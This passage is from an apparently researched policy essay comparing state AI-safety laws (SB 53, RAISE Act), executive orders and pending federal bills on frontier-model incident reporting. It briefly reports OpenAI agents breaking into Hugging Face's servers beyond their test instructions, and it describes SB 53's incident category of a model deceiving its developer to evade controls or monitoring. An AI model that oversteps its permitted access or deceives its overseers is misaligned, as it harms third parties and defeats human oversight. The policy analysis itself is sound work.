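An executive order could not do most of this. A President can invite engineers to call a hotline, but cannot cancel their confidentiality agreements or give them a new right to sue a private employer.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the chips and notices an undeclared training run would have to use California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. New York's final Act has no whistleblower provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

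California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and New York will require a report within 72 hours of a developer having good reason to believe that one has occurred. Both states require a warning to the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay".

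These deadlines matter only if the incident counts, and the attack on Hugging Face may not have. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone obtains or tampers with a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

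A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody has reported anything like that from Hugging Face, so only the last category could apply.

That category excludes behaviour in a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had told the models to hack but, as KQED points out, not to break into another company's servers, so the exclusion probably would not protect it. OpenAI could still argue that its agents exploited a badly built test environment and did not deceive anyone. The law's definition is too narrow, because it leaves doubt about whether an attack by 700 agents on another company is covered. An analysis for the California legislature shows that late amendments limited some of the categories to incidents that cause actual harm. New York uses the same four categories, so its shorter deadline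 would not have helped.

A statute can include a procedure for changing its threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check. Only the legislature can change the threshold. New York's office will include any recommended changes in annual reports from 2028, and in the meantime it can write rules that add reporting requirements. The European Commission can change its threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

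Both state laws could also make a federal standard enforceable even if Congress never enacted it. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal "law, regulation, or guidance document" whose incident-reporting rules are roughly as strict as SB 53's, or stricter. A developer may then choose to follow the federal rules instead, but breaking them violates California law. New York's Act contains a similar provision. So if the White House task force published suitable guidance on incidents, a state could enforce it, though only against developers that opted in.

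### A law still needs staff

New York has started to prepare for the RAISE Act. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the state's AI office made its first full-time hire in September. The office opened registration on 10 November, and a week later the state's Attorney General announced a separate unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers will share the cost of running the office, a charge that an executive order cannot impose. This gives the office a source of money that does not depend on the yearly budget.

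The office still has very few people to oversee some of the world's richest companies. It has no express power to inspect, so it will depend heavily on what developers choose to write down.

### The case against legislating

Opponents of legislation argue that AI changes too quickly for statutes to keep up. Officials finished the framework under Executive Order 14409 within two months of the order. New York's RAISE Act took longer. Legislators passed the first version in 2025, and the governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Developers do not have to comply until 2027.

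This comparison makes executive action look better than it should, because the fast scheme was voluntary. Biden's compulsory scheme was still only a proposed rule when Trump revoked the underlying order, nearly fifteen months after Biden signed it. A statute takes longer to pass but also longer to repeal, which is a considerable advantage for developers who have to build record-keeping systems and for officials who want to compare reports from year to year.

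A more serious worry is that legislators will write a poor measure into law. California and New York both use 10^26 operations, Biden's provisional number, which will become a worse guide to danger as training methods and budgets change. A President could correct the number in a day, but legislators may leave it unchanged for a decade because they are busy or because companies just below the threshold lobby against any change.

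But Congress could create the duty to report and set the penalties without fixing a permanent threshold, by requiring the Commerce Secretary to choose the number and review it every year. The EU's AI Act works roughly like this. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General update the definition of a covered model, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but legislators removed that power before they passed the bill.

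A statute that let an agency set the threshold would probably survive a court challenge. The Supreme Court requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it has not struck down a federal statute for lacking one since 1935. An instruction to cover the models most likely to threaten national security should be enough.

The greater danger is political, because a Secretary who disliked the law could raise the threshold to 10^30 operations and exempt everyone even though the law remained in force. Congress could prevent this by requiring its approval for any change of more than a factor of ten. It could also require the Secretary to publish reasons that a court could review.

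Bargaining over a bill can weaken other requirements as well as the threshold. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, and New York's bill also included audits at one stage, but neither final law requires them. The record of the past three years suggests that a President acting alone would not have insisted on more. Neither Biden's order nor Trump's required audits, and the auditors promised under the Accord will have no statutory powers.

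A federal statute could reduce what developers have to disclose if Congress overrode the state laws and replaced them with something weaker. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it. Supporters of reporting should therefore judge a federal bill by its text and not welcome it just because it would be a statute.

### Where the federal bills stand

Congress came closer than usual to acting in September 2026, but it did not act. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported on 15 September that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. In 2025 the two had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit their most advanced models to an Energy Department testing programme. A developer that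 released such a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day, a thousand times New York's daily penalty for failing to register.

Wider bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled by the end of the month. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November elections.

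On 29 September, a Republican objection blocked a bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, that would have made government review of frontier models mandatory. Warner had apparently tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, so the defeat is little evidence of how a full vote would go. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

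The six companies signed the Accord at the White House the same day. House Speaker Mike Johnson attended and pledged "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The vice president gave a speech praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

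The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 is at an earlier stage. In July the Congressional Research Service described it as a discussion draft that would outline frameworks for transparency and assessment, along with security testing of frontier models. Sponsors circulate a discussion draft for comment before they introduce a bill, so neither chamber can vote on it yet.

The Congressional Research Service also lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, H.R. 6356, among bills that would require developers to evaluate certain models before release. That bill is mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so officials would learn little from it about whether a model can hack into a bank.

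As of 6 December, none of these proposals appears to have become law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
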